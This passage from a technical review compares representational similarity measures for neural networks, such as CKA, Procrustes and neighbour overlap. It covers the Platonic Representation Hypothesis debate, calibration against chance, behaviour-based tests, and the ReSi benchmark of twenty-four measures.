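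Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. They gave each picture to a vision model and its caption to a language model, so each pair formed one matching row. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, using ten nearest neighbours, and kept the highest score. Better-performing language models had higher scores.

In February 2026, Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models, and calibrated each score against shuffled captions. The table gives the correlation between each score and the language model's capability.

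| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKA restricted to near neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

All four measures showed a similar trend before calibration. Two of them lost much of it afterwards, which suggests that wider layers and more layers had inflated their trends, and that this part of the evidence for convergence was an artefact. SVCCA also lost its trend. Another version of CKA, which depends mainly on the distances between close inputs, showed no alignment after calibration.

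Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart inputs are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a weaker form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A test with video models and language models showed the same contrast between neighbour-based measures and CKA.

A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, so "largely lost" is a fairer description than "disappeared". The 204 pairs make the evidence look stronger than it is, because each language model appears in 17 of them. A trend with language capability is therefore based on only 12 models from three families.

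### Neighbours, trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected in September that this comparison had changed two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper therefore added a global measure that ignores distances, and versions of both measures that use distances.

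Their global measure is the share of links that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common. In the cat, dog and truck example, the tree joins the cat to the dog and the cat to the truck. On the same 204 pairs, the tree score rose with model size much as the neighbour score did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. concluded that networks also converge globally, as long as one compares which inputs are related rather than how far apart they are.

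To bring distances in, they gave each shared link the weight

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log d_X-\log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two networks, after rescaling, and a smaller $\tau$ demands closer agreement. The last two columns show how much of the original score remained.

| $\tau$ | Weight of a link 10% longer in one network | Neighbours | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
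| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule necessarily lowers the score, so it is more informative that the trend with model size also flattened, for both neighbours and trees. The same pattern appeared in 143 pairs of video and text models. These results support Gröger and colleagues on distances but challenge their restriction to local structure.

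*From Plato to Aristotle*, published in October, casts doubt on the evidence from trees. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise replacing a longer link with that one would shorten the tree. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that the two models' trees shared. Much of the 0.968 correlation therefore follows from how the measures are defined.

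The remaining links matched more often than chance in 93 per cent of pairs at the middle layers and in all pairs at the last layers, but with no established trend with model size. The two studies are in real conflict here, since both interpret the same kind of overlap between similar models. On present evidence, the trees share some structure beyond nearest neighbours, but larger models have not been shown to share more of it.

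### Whether calibration removed a real trend

The October paper also disputes that the CKA trend disappears. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the highest score among all pairs of layers. This correctly tests whether the best match beats chance, but it can distort comparisons between models. The best match may come from one pair of layers, while the chance threshold comes from another pair with a higher effective dimension.

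Suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.30 and its threshold is 0.10. Its calibrated score is (0.30 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.22. A larger model has a best CKA of 0.36, but one of its other layers raises the threshold to 0.25, so its calibrated score is (0.36 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.15. The larger model looks less similar after calibration, although its best-matching layer may have the same chance level as the small model's.

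*From Plato to Aristotle* tested this on four families of language models. The figures below are rank correlations between linear CKA and model size, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When the comparison used a fixed layer (the middle or the last) instead, the calibrated trend kept its original sign in all four families. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so a perfect ordering would occur by chance one time in six.

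The choice of the maximum is only part of the explanation, because calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, to −0.88, contrary to the paper's prediction. Calibration changed the trend of debiased CKA, which has a chance level of zero, by at most 0.06 in any of the four families. Gröger and colleagues find little evidence of global convergence after calibration, while *From Plato to Aristotle* treats the question as open.

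Data preparation also affects the results. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each response to the same length. At the middle layers of BLOOMZ models, the size trend with clipping was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest neighbours once chance was subtracted. Without clipping, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. So in this one model family, at one depth, the neighbour trend also reversed without any change in the models or the measure.

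### How near a neighbour has to be

*Back into Plato's Cave* found that agreement on neighbours collapses with a large pool of images unless the number of neighbours grows too. Enlarging the pool changes what the measure tests, so the collapse may not be evidence against the Aristotelian hypothesis. The ten nearest of 256 pictures are the closest 4 per cent, while the ten nearest of 16,384 are the closest 0.06 per cent and often differ only in detail.

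*From Plato to Aristotle* measured the effect of pool size on 15 pairs of vision and language models. As the pool grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures, the median overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the score rose from about twice chance to about fourteen times chance. Yet at the larger size, a typical pair of models shared only one neighbour for every twelve pictures. When the number of neighbours was a fixed share of the pool, the overlap stayed nearly constant.

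*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) seems to contradict Gröger and colleagues more directly. It compares 16 language models using a version of RSA that can concentrate on nearby sentences. The average score rose from about 0.10 with neighbourhoods of 0.5 per cent of the sentences to 0.31 at 20 per cent and 0.53 for all sentences. The models' representations were therefore more similar in their broad layout than in their close neighbours.

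Wu and Khosla point out that this is compatible with the earlier result, because they asked where models agree most now, whereas Gröger and colleagues asked which kind of agreement increases with capability. Local agreement can rise with capability and still be well below global agreement that is high but flat. Some of the drop for nearby sentences may come from their narrower range of distances, since the same amount of noise lowers a correlation more when the range is narrow. The method does not necessarily produce such a drop, though. In an artificial example with matching neighbourhoods but rearranged groups, it gave 1.00 locally and 0.14 globally.

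### Where the measures agree

Many conclusions stay the same when the measure changes. Feather and colleagues cite studies of the rodent entorhinal cortex, primate vision and human hearing in which regression and measures that involve no fitting led to similar conclusions about which architectures and training objectives work best. These studies compare broad groups of models, so their results are compatible with the reversals that Soni and colleagues found between individual models.

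*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization during scene perception* (2025) reported as its main finding that visual information follows two routes through the cortex, and this result appeared with both debiased CKA and RSA. The two measures had a correlation of 0.91 across small regions of the cortex. CKA gave relatively higher scores to an object-selective region and lower ones to early visual areas, because it emphasises the strongest components.

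*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* reports that RSA, CKA and Procrustes rank 27 representations similarly in a study of speech models. Much of that agreement comes from the large gap between trained models and simple controls.

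## Tests against what the models do

Ding and colleagues proposed in 2021 to use the networks' behaviour as outside evidence for deciding between measures that disagree. They treat a measure as a diagnostic test for whether two representations are essentially the same or importantly different. Like a medical test, it should be both sensitive and specific. A measure is sensitive if it responds to changes that alter what a network can do, and specific if it does not respond to changes that leave this unaltered.

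### Two warm-up tests

Ding and colleagues began with two tests that relied on intuition about which changes matter. They used BERT base, a language model with 12 layers of 768 units, and compared linear CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes, all expressed as distances.

The specificity test compared models trained with different random seeds. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Two models that differ only in their seeds usually make similar predictions on familiar kinds of data, so a measure should put their corresponding layers close together. On average over five pairs of models, PWCCA put layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better and distinguished the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes came in between and distinguished layers only when they were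 at least four or five apart.

In the sensitivity test, Ding and colleagues deleted a layer's principal components, the directions along which its activity varies, starting with the weakest. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the layer's activity, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probe was right 80 per cent of the time with the last layer intact, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They counted a deletion as detected once the layer was farther from its original version than two models with different seeds were from each other.

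| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA missed most of the damage because it gives so much weight to the strongest components. PWCCA detected the damage first, even though the large distance it measures between seeds gave it a high detection threshold.

### Distance and differences in accuracy

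To replace intuition with something measurable, Ding and colleagues turned both tests into one procedure:

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, such as depth or seed.
2. Measure an accuracy *f* for each one. This can be the accuracy of a probe trained on the layer, or of the whole network on some task.
3. Choose the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference, *A*.
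4. For every representation *B* in the set, compute the distance *d*(*A*, *B*) and the accuracy gap |*f*(*A*) − *f*(*B*)|.
5. Report the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps.

The correlation falls if a measure gives a large distance where accuracy is the same or a small distance where accuracy differs a lot, so it tests both specificity and sensitivity. Ding and colleagues don't expect the correlation to reach 1, because a measure has to register every important difference between two representations, while an accuracy reflects only one kind.

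They built four benchmarks this way. The table gives the Spearman rank correlations. PWCCA has no scores for the image networks because their layers had more units than there were inputs.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Layer depth and seed, language | Matching questions to answers (probe) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| | Film reviews (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
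| 1. Layer depth and seed, images | 100 kinds of object (probe) | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| | House numbers (probe) | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| 2. Deleted components and seed, language | Film reviews (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 3. Fine-tuning seed, language | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 4. Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, language | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
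| 4. Training seed, images | Distorted photographs | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

The first two benchmarks confirm the warm-up tests. PWCCA does worst when depth matters more than seed, and CKA does worst when components are missing. These benchmarks are also the easier ones because one large factor drives both quantities. For example, probe accuracy changes strongly with depth, so a measure scores well if it simply gives larger distances between layers that are further apart.

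The third benchmark has no such factor. It uses 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model, each fine-tuned with a different seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on pairs that share their words but not their meaning, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". All three measures tracked these differences moderately well, although they compared the models only on ordinary pairs. Differences in activity on familiar inputs can therefore help predict how models will differ on unfamiliar ones.

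The ranking of the measures on this benchmark depends on the layer. CKA had the highest correlation in layers 6 and 7 (0.64 and 0.66) but fell to 0.19 in layer 12. In layers 8 to 12, resampling the models showed that PWCCA did significantly better than Procrustes, and Procrustes did significantly better than CKA. Plain CCA, which Ding and colleagues left out of their main comparison, had an average correlation of 0.58 over the 12 layers, slightly higher than any of these three.

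Every measure failed on the fourth benchmark. Its language models differed in both their pretraining and their fine-tuning seeds, and no correlation exceeded 0.24. For the image networks, the Procrustes correlation ranged from −0.23 to 0.17 across 19 kinds of distortion. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these sets, or that two sources of randomness are harder to account for than one. They left the benchmark as a challenge for future measures. *From Layers to Networks* reports the best results so far on Ding and colleagues' out-of-distribution tests, using random-walk versions of CKA and distance correlation, a related measure.

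Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes because it performs consistently. It was never last of the three measures on a language task, but its average on those tasks was only slightly higher, at 0.58 against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. A different choice of tasks could easily change the order.

### Random seeds reconsidered

The third benchmark also undermines the first warm-up test, which rests on the assumption that changing the seed makes no important difference. In the 100 fine-tuned models, the seed alone changed accuracy on the misleading pairs by tens of percentage points. PWCCA, which had failed the warm-up because it was too sensitive to seeds, tracked those changes best of the three measures. Ding and colleagues revised their view, concluding that some of the sensitivity to seeds reflects real differences in function.

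PWCCA's scores on the first benchmark show that it is still too sensitive to seeds when the relevant difference is depth. But a researcher who ran only the warm-up would have counted all of its sensitivity to seeds as error. Many tests of similarity measures assume that networks that differ only in seed should count as similar, and this result is a reason to check that assumption against the networks' behaviour on difficult inputs.

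### Equal accuracy can hide different errors

Accuracy is a coarse description of behaviour. Suppose two classifiers each get 800 of 1,000 pictures right. The accuracy gap is zero whether they fail on the same 200 pictures or on 200 different ones. A measure that reported a large distance in the second case would score worse on a test based on accuracy gaps, even though the classifiers do behave differently.

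Ding and colleagues reduce this problem by using the most accurate model as the reference. If the reference is right on 95 per cent of inputs and another model is right on 60 per cent, their predictions must differ on at least 35 per cent. They note that two inaccurate models could have similar accuracy but make quite different mistakes. The choice of reference helps little when all the models have nearly the same accuracy, which may partly explain the failures on the fourth benchmark.

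A more direct solution is to compare the models' decisions input by input. Cohen's kappa, for example, measures how often two classifiers are right or wrong together, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{o-e}{1-e},\qquad e=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here *o* is the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies. For the two classifiers above, *e* is 0.68. If they fail on the same pictures, *o* and kappa are both 1. If they never fail on the same picture, *o* is 0.60 and kappa is −0.25.

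Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, used kappa and eight other comparisons of this kind to test eight similarity measures. The tests covered 19 vision models, including untrained versions of four architectures, and 20 sets of images. Seventeen sets showed familiar objects in altered form, such as sketches, silhouettes or images with added noise. The other three required the models to classify textures, flowers or faces. Two tests in the ReSi benchmark also use models' predictions.

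For each set, they recorded the activity of every model's penultimate layer and trained a linear readout on it to classify the images. They then compared the readouts' decisions on new images in nine ways. One used the probabilities assigned to each class, three used the pattern of confusions between classes, and five used which images each readout got right. This gave a table of how similarly each pair of models behaved. A similarity measure gave a second table of how similar each pair's representations were, and the measure's score was the correlation between the two tables. The scores below are averages over the image sets. The first column comes from the original version of the paper by Bo and colleagues, which had only the 17 sets of altered images.

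| Measure | 17 image sets | 20 image sets |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Adding new tasks left the order unchanged. Bo and colleagues argue that linear predictivity scored low because it is flexible. Regression can map a complex representation onto a simpler one, so it predicts the activity of untrained networks well from that of trained ones. They conclude that researchers who care about function should prefer measures of overall geometry, such as Procrustes and CKA.

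The result depends heavily on the untrained networks. At least four of the 19 models are untrained, so at least 60 of the 171 pairs combine a trained network with an untrained one. The networks in such a pair behave very differently, so a measure can score well just by separating trained from untrained networks. Procrustes separates them very clearly, with an average score for two trained networks that is 3.73 standard deviations above its average for a trained and an untrained one. The same gap is 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly coarse distinctions. The study is therefore good evidence that Procrustes and CKA detect the effects of training, but weaker evidence that they can identify which of two trained models behaves more like a third.

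The small image sets also put CCA at a disadvantage. Most have 1,500 images or fewer, while most of the layers have at least 2,048 units, so plain CCA gives almost any two layers a perfect score. Its low correlation with behaviour may come from the shortage of images as much as from its insensitivity to stretching.

Bo and colleagues also defend behaviour as a standard because the behavioural comparisons agree with each other, with an average correlation of 0.85, against 0.58 for the similarity measures. Some of this agreement arises because five of the nine comparisons use the same record of right and wrong answers. Two of those, the Hamming distance and the agreement score, are the same quantity on different scales.

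The choice of behaviour also determines which differences a measure is credited for detecting. Soft matching, which compares single units, was the best measure at separating two families of architecture, convolutional networks and transformers. The behavioural comparisons barely separated them, so this ability did not count in its favour. The transformers were more accurate, but the two families made similar kinds of error. A researcher who wants to know whether two systems are built alike would need a different test.

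### Information that a network has but does not use

A difference in behaviour between two networks may come from their final classifiers rather than from their hidden representations. The third and fourth benchmarks of Ding and colleagues are open to this objection because they compare one hidden layer at a time with the accuracy of the whole network. If two models have the same hidden activity and differ only in their last layer of weights, a distance of zero is correct, but these benchmarks count it as a failure.

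Bo and colleagues trained a new readout on each layer, which removes the original classifier from the comparison. The test then measures what information is available in a layer, and the network itself may not use that information.

In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) ablated (disabled) groups of units in a network. They measured how much each ablation reduced the network's own performance and how much it reduced what a linear decoder could read from the layer. Every similarity measure they tested tracked the drop in decoding more closely than the drop in network performance. Procrustes and CKA did better on average than regularised versions of CCA, but their advantage was smaller for network performance.

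This fits the finding by Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams that CKA and CCA can be understood as the average agreement between linear decoders. Such a measure should track decodable information, but its formula doesn't include the later layers that use that information. The units that hold decodable information are often not the ones a network depends on. In *Much Easier Said than Done*, Hayne and colleagues (2022) found only a weak relationship between the units that probes identified and the units whose removal harmed performance in four image networks.

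The appropriate standard depends on the question. Probe accuracy suits questions about what an observer could decode from a brain area or a layer, and ablation suits questions about what the system relies on, although disabling some of a network's units may make it behave oddly. Bo and colleagues concede that their results assume one kind of readout. Some neurons may draw on only a few units, and a readout of that kind could favour measures that compare single units.

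### Same behaviour, different insides

The most basic objection is that networks can behave alike but differ internally, as Braun and colleagues proved for linear networks. A test that requires a measure to ignore every change that doesn't affect behaviour would penalise the measure for detecting these differences.

*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* gives more extreme examples from model stitching. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained adapter, and count the two networks as functionally similar if the combination works. Stitching succeeded between models trained on entirely different tasks and different kinds of data. Even clustered random noise could replace the early layers of an image classifier, presumably because the adapter only had to assign each cluster to a class.

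Bo and colleagues reply that the objection overstates their requirement. They accept that networks with similar behaviour may work differently inside, and want only that a measure not give high similarity to networks whose behaviour differs greatly. This requirement is reasonable, but their score, a correlation, does not match it. The correlation also falls when a measure gives low similarity to two networks that behave alike, which they say is not a fault. A score that penalised only high similarity between networks that behave very differently would fit their argument better, though it would need a safeguard against measures that give every pair low similarity.

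Another reply is to test more behaviour, using less familiar inputs and more detailed tasks. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two networks may agree merely because the inputs are easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to bring out differences. Almudévar and Ortega prove that functional similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on any coarser task derived from it. For instance, networks that are similar at identifying dog breeds are also similar at telling terriers from hounds, but the reverse does not hold. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the input, and the closer the tasks come to this, the less the networks can differ undetected in the information they contain.

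For some networks, the outputs even determine the last hidden layer almost completely. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider networks that compute the probability of an answer *y* to an input *x* as

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y')\big)}$$

where *f*(*x*) is the last hidden layer's activity and *g*(*y*) is a vector of weights for each answer. Many language models and image classifiers have this form. Suppose two such networks have last layers of the same size and give exactly the same probabilities for every input. If the vectors *f*(*x*) and *g*(*y*) also vary in every direction of the layer's space, then an invertible linear map turns one network's last layer into the other's.

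That condition on the vectors can hold only if the model has more possible answers than the layer has units. GPT-2, an early language model, easily meets this requirement, with about 50,000 possible next tokens and a layer width on the order of thousands. Most of the vision models that Bo and colleagues used do not, because they have 1,000 classes and at least 2,048 units.

The guarantee also requires the outputs to be exactly equal. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two networks can have very different last layers when their outputs are nearly equal by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose one network gives a picture a 99.99 per cent probability of being a dog, 0.009 per cent of being a cat and 0.001 per cent of being a truck, while another swaps the cat and truck probabilities. The KL divergence is only about 0.0002, because it gives little weight to improbable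 answers. Yet the first network represents the picture as more like a cat, and the second as more like a truck. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which performed about equally well but had clearly different representations.

Comparing the logarithms of the probabilities preserves such differences. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on these logarithms and prove that the last layers must be close to linearly equivalent when it is small. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives a related guarantee for logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. A benchmark that records only accuracy or the chosen labels therefore discards the part of the behaviour that is most informative about the representation.

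These theorems treat two networks' last hidden layers as equivalent if any invertible linear map connects them, as CCA does. But CCA agreed least with behaviour in the experiments of Bo and colleagues. Apart from the shortage of images, the likely reason is that a readout trained on limited data learns strong directions more easily than weak ones. Stretching a layer therefore changes what the readout learns, even though an ideal readout could compensate. The theorems also apply only to the last hidden layer, so two networks with identical outputs can still differ in every earlier layer.

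## The ReSi benchmark: six tests of twenty-four measures

Networks that behave identically can still differ inside, so behaviour alone cannot establish which representations are alike. Klabunde and colleagues presented the ReSi benchmark at ICLR in 2025. Two of its six tests check similarity measures against the networks' behaviour, as Ding and colleagues did, an approach the researchers call grounding by prediction. The other four use what they call grounding by design, in which the way they trained the networks, or the position of the layers, determines which representations should be more alike.

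### The networks and the data

ReSi covers 24 measures from all six families in the survey, 14 architectures and seven datasets.

| Domain | Architectures | Datasets | Inputs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT, P-GNN | Cora and OGBN-Arxiv (topics of papers that cite one another), Flickr (categories of linked photographs) | 1,000 for Cora, 10,000 for the others |
| Language | BERT, ALBERT, SmolLM2 | SST2 (whether a film review is positive), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | The validation sets |
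| Vision | ResNet18, ResNet34, ResNet101, VGG11, VGG19, ViT-B/32, ViT-L/32 | ImageNet100 and CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object each) | 5,000 and 10,000 |

The graph networks classify each item from its own features and those of the items linked to it. P-GNN needed too much memory for any dataset except Cora, so 30 combinations of architecture and dataset remain.

Klabunde and colleagues trained the graph networks, ResNets and VGGs from scratch. The two vision transformers (ViT) started from weights pretrained on a larger image collection, and the language models started from public pretrained versions. Fine-tuning with different seeds changes BERT very little, so each copy of BERT started from a different pretrained version. All copies of ALBERT started from the same pretrained version, as did all copies of SmolLM2.

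Five of the six tests use only the last hidden layer. For BERT and ALBERT, they use the activity at the special token that the classifier reads, and for SmolLM2, the activity at the last token of the prompt. Klabunde and colleagues chose this layer because the predictions come directly from it, which lets them use the predictions to check whether a network has, for example, learned to rely on a shortcut.

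ReSi computes CKA with a linear kernel. For RSA, it uses Pearson correlation to compare inputs and rank correlation to compare the two resulting tables. SVCCA keeps the usual 99 per cent of the variance, and the neighbour measures use the ten nearest inputs by cosine similarity.

### Two tests against predictions

For each combination of architecture and dataset, Klabunde and colleagues trained ten networks that differ only in their seeds, which gives 45 pairs. The first test checks whether a measure gives two networks a lower similarity score the more they differ in accuracy. The result is the rank correlation between the pairs' similarity scores and their differences in accuracy, with the sign set so that 1 is ideal.

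Unlike Ding and colleagues, ReSi compares all pairs and not only those that include the most accurate network, so equal accuracy can more often hide different mistakes. The second test avoids this problem by comparing the same networks' predictions input by input. It does so in two ways. One is the share of inputs to which the two networks assign different labels. The other is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between their class probabilities *p* and *q*:

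$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

The divergence is zero if the two networks give the same probabilities and positive if their confidence differs, even when they choose the same label.

### Three tests with groups of networks

The next three tests use groups of five networks. Networks in the same group were trained the same way with different seeds, while one aspect of the training differed between groups. Two networks from the same group should be more similar than two from different groups.

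In the label test, the researchers replaced some of the training labels with random ones, which a network can only memorise. In the shortcut test, they added a feature that reveals the label. This was a small dot with one colour per class for images, an extra token before the sentence for BERT and ALBERT, and a code attached to each item's features for graphs. They then gave all groups the same test inputs, with random shortcuts. In the augmentation test, they altered the training data to different degrees for different groups, by removing graph links, changing words or adding noise to images, and compared the groups on unaltered inputs.

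| What varies between groups | Graphs | BERT on SST2 | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random training labels | 0, 25, 100% | 0, 75, 100% | 0, 50, 75% |
| Training inputs with a correct shortcut | 0, 50, 100% | 56, 89, 100% | 0, 75, 100% |
| Alteration of training data | 0, 20, 80% of links removed | 0, 100% of words | Low, medium, maximum noise |

The lowest shortcut rate for SST2 is 56 per cent because the task has only two labels, and a token that always indicated the wrong label would reveal the right one just as reliably.

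Klabunde and colleagues usually trained more groups of networks than they used, and kept only those whose accuracies clearly differed. This confirms that the training had an effect, but it also makes the tests easier, because no measure has to distinguish networks whose training differed only slightly. They left the vision transformers out of the augmentation test on CIFAR-100 because the groups' accuracies did not clearly differ.

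The label test also makes the questionable assumption that networks trained on entirely random labels are similar to one another. In the graph experiments, each seed produces its own set of random labels, so the five networks trained this way memorised five different sets and may well be dissimilar. A measure still loses points if it scores them as dissimilar.

ReSi scores the grouping tests in two ways. The conformity rate is how often a network is more similar to one from its own group than to one from another group. Guessing gives 0.5. The main score is the area under the precision–recall curve. ReSi ranks all pairs from most to least similar, finds the share of same-group pairs up to and including each same-group pair, and averages these shares. For example, two groups of two networks give six pairs, two of them within a group. If those two rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and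 2/4, and the score is 0.75.

The chance level of this score is about the share of pairs that lie within a group. Every test in ReSi uses two or three groups. Two groups of five networks give 45 pairs, 20 of them within a group, so chance is 0.44. Three groups give 105 pairs, 30 of them within a group, so chance is 0.29. Uniformity, one of the descriptive statistics, scores 0.17 in several vision tests. With three groups, that is close to the lowest possible score of 0.16, whereas with five groups it would be the chance level.

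### The order of the layers

The sixth test compares layers within one network. It reuses the ten networks from the first two tests, except for the graph networks, which had too few layers. Klabunde and colleagues trained five new ones with five inner layers. Since each layer transforms the output of the one before, they expect similarity to fall as layers get further apart. Layers 2 and 5, for instance, should be at least as similar as layers 1 and 6. Each measure gets two scores, the share of such comparisons that match this expectation and the rank correlation between the similarity and closeness of layers, averaged over networks.

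The expectation is reasonable but not guaranteed to hold, because a layer can undo a change made by the one before it. Many networks also have connections that skip layers, a known complication that Klabunde and colleagues ruled out by recording activity only at points that no connection bypasses.

For the ResNets and VGGs, the test uses the last six layers, most of which produce responses at many positions in the picture. The benchmark averages these responses down to a 7 by 7 grid and treats each unit at each position as a column. Some measures require more inputs than columns, or would run too slowly on such wide matrices. For those, the benchmark treats positions as rows and keeps one row in 49. Because the measures do not all receive the same data, some of the differences in their vision scores on this test may come from how the data was prepared.

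### Reading a row of results

The table gives the scores of seven measures for BERT on SST2. The two Procrustes rows differ only in whether the researchers scaled each matrix to the same overall size. "Concentricity" is a descriptive statistic, the average cosine similarity between each input's row and the mean row.

| Measure | Accuracy | Output (JSD) | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layer order |
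|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| *k*-NN Jaccard | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes, rescaled | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes, not rescaled | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Concentricity | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
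| *Chance* | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0 |

The columns are on different scales. CKA's 0.38 for shortcuts is above chance, while Jaccard's 0.39 for augmentation is below it, because the augmentation test has only two groups. A correlation of 0.39 in the accuracy column would be better than any measure in ReSi achieved there.

PWCCA orders the layers perfectly but does worse than chance on four of the other five tests and only slightly better than chance on the shortcut test. Concentricity scores almost perfectly on the label test, even though it reduces each network to a single number that doesn't show which inputs the network represents as similar. It scores well because training on random labels changes how tightly the activity clusters around its mean. So a measure can pass a grouping test by detecting any side effect of the training, without comparing the two networks' responses to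 individual inputs.

### No measure leads everywhere

Klabunde and colleagues ranked the 24 measures within every combination of test, dataset and architecture. Across all tests, linear CKA ranks first in language, eighth in vision and eleventh in graphs. The little-used Jaccard measure does best in vision, and the neighbour measures, including Jaccard, do well in graphs. The rescaled Procrustes distance always ranks in the upper half, while RSA and SVCCA do not stand out.

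Ranks exaggerate some differences in score. For ResNet18 on ImageNet100, twelve measures score 1.00 on the shortcut test. Tied measures all receive the best rank of their group, so if these twelve are exactly tied, a measure that scores 0.99 ranks thirteenth.

The 24 measures also include near-duplicates. The angle version of the rescaled Procrustes distance puts pairs in the same order as the distance, so the two have almost identical scores throughout. The GULP distance and the eigenspace overlap score are also closely related. GULP normally includes a penalty on large weights, but ReSi sets it to zero. The squared GULP distance between two layers of *p* units is then $2p-2\sum_i\rho_i^2$, where $\rho_i$ are the canonical correlations. The eigenspace overlap score depends on the same sum, since it equals $\sum_i\rho_i^2/p$ apart from centring. On GraphSAGE networks trained on Flickr, the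 scores of these two measures differ by at most 0.01 on each of the six tests. If one measure in such a pair ranks high, the other does too, and every measure below them drops an extra place.

### The effect of preparing the data

The two Procrustes rows in the BERT table show the effect of rescaling. It lowers the label test score from 0.86 to 0.49, probably because networks trained on random labels differ from the others in the overall size of their activity, which rescaling removes. But rescaling raises the augmentation score from 0.43 to 0.52, and for ResNet18 from 0.58 to 0.71, so neither version is better in general. Klabunde and colleagues suggest using such comparisons to learn about the networks. If rescaling consistently lowers scores, the size of the activity probably carries meaning.

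The choice of what to record can matter even more. Klabunde and colleagues repeated the language tests for BERT and ALBERT with the activity averaged over all tokens, instead of taken from the one token that the classifier reads. For BERT on SST2, the correlation with accuracy differences changed as follows:

| Measure | Classifier's token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 |
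| *k*-NN Jaccard | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Procrustes, rescaled | −0.14 | 0.34 |

Both columns cover the same networks with the same accuracies, but these measures appear to track accuracy only in the second.

### Significance with ten networks

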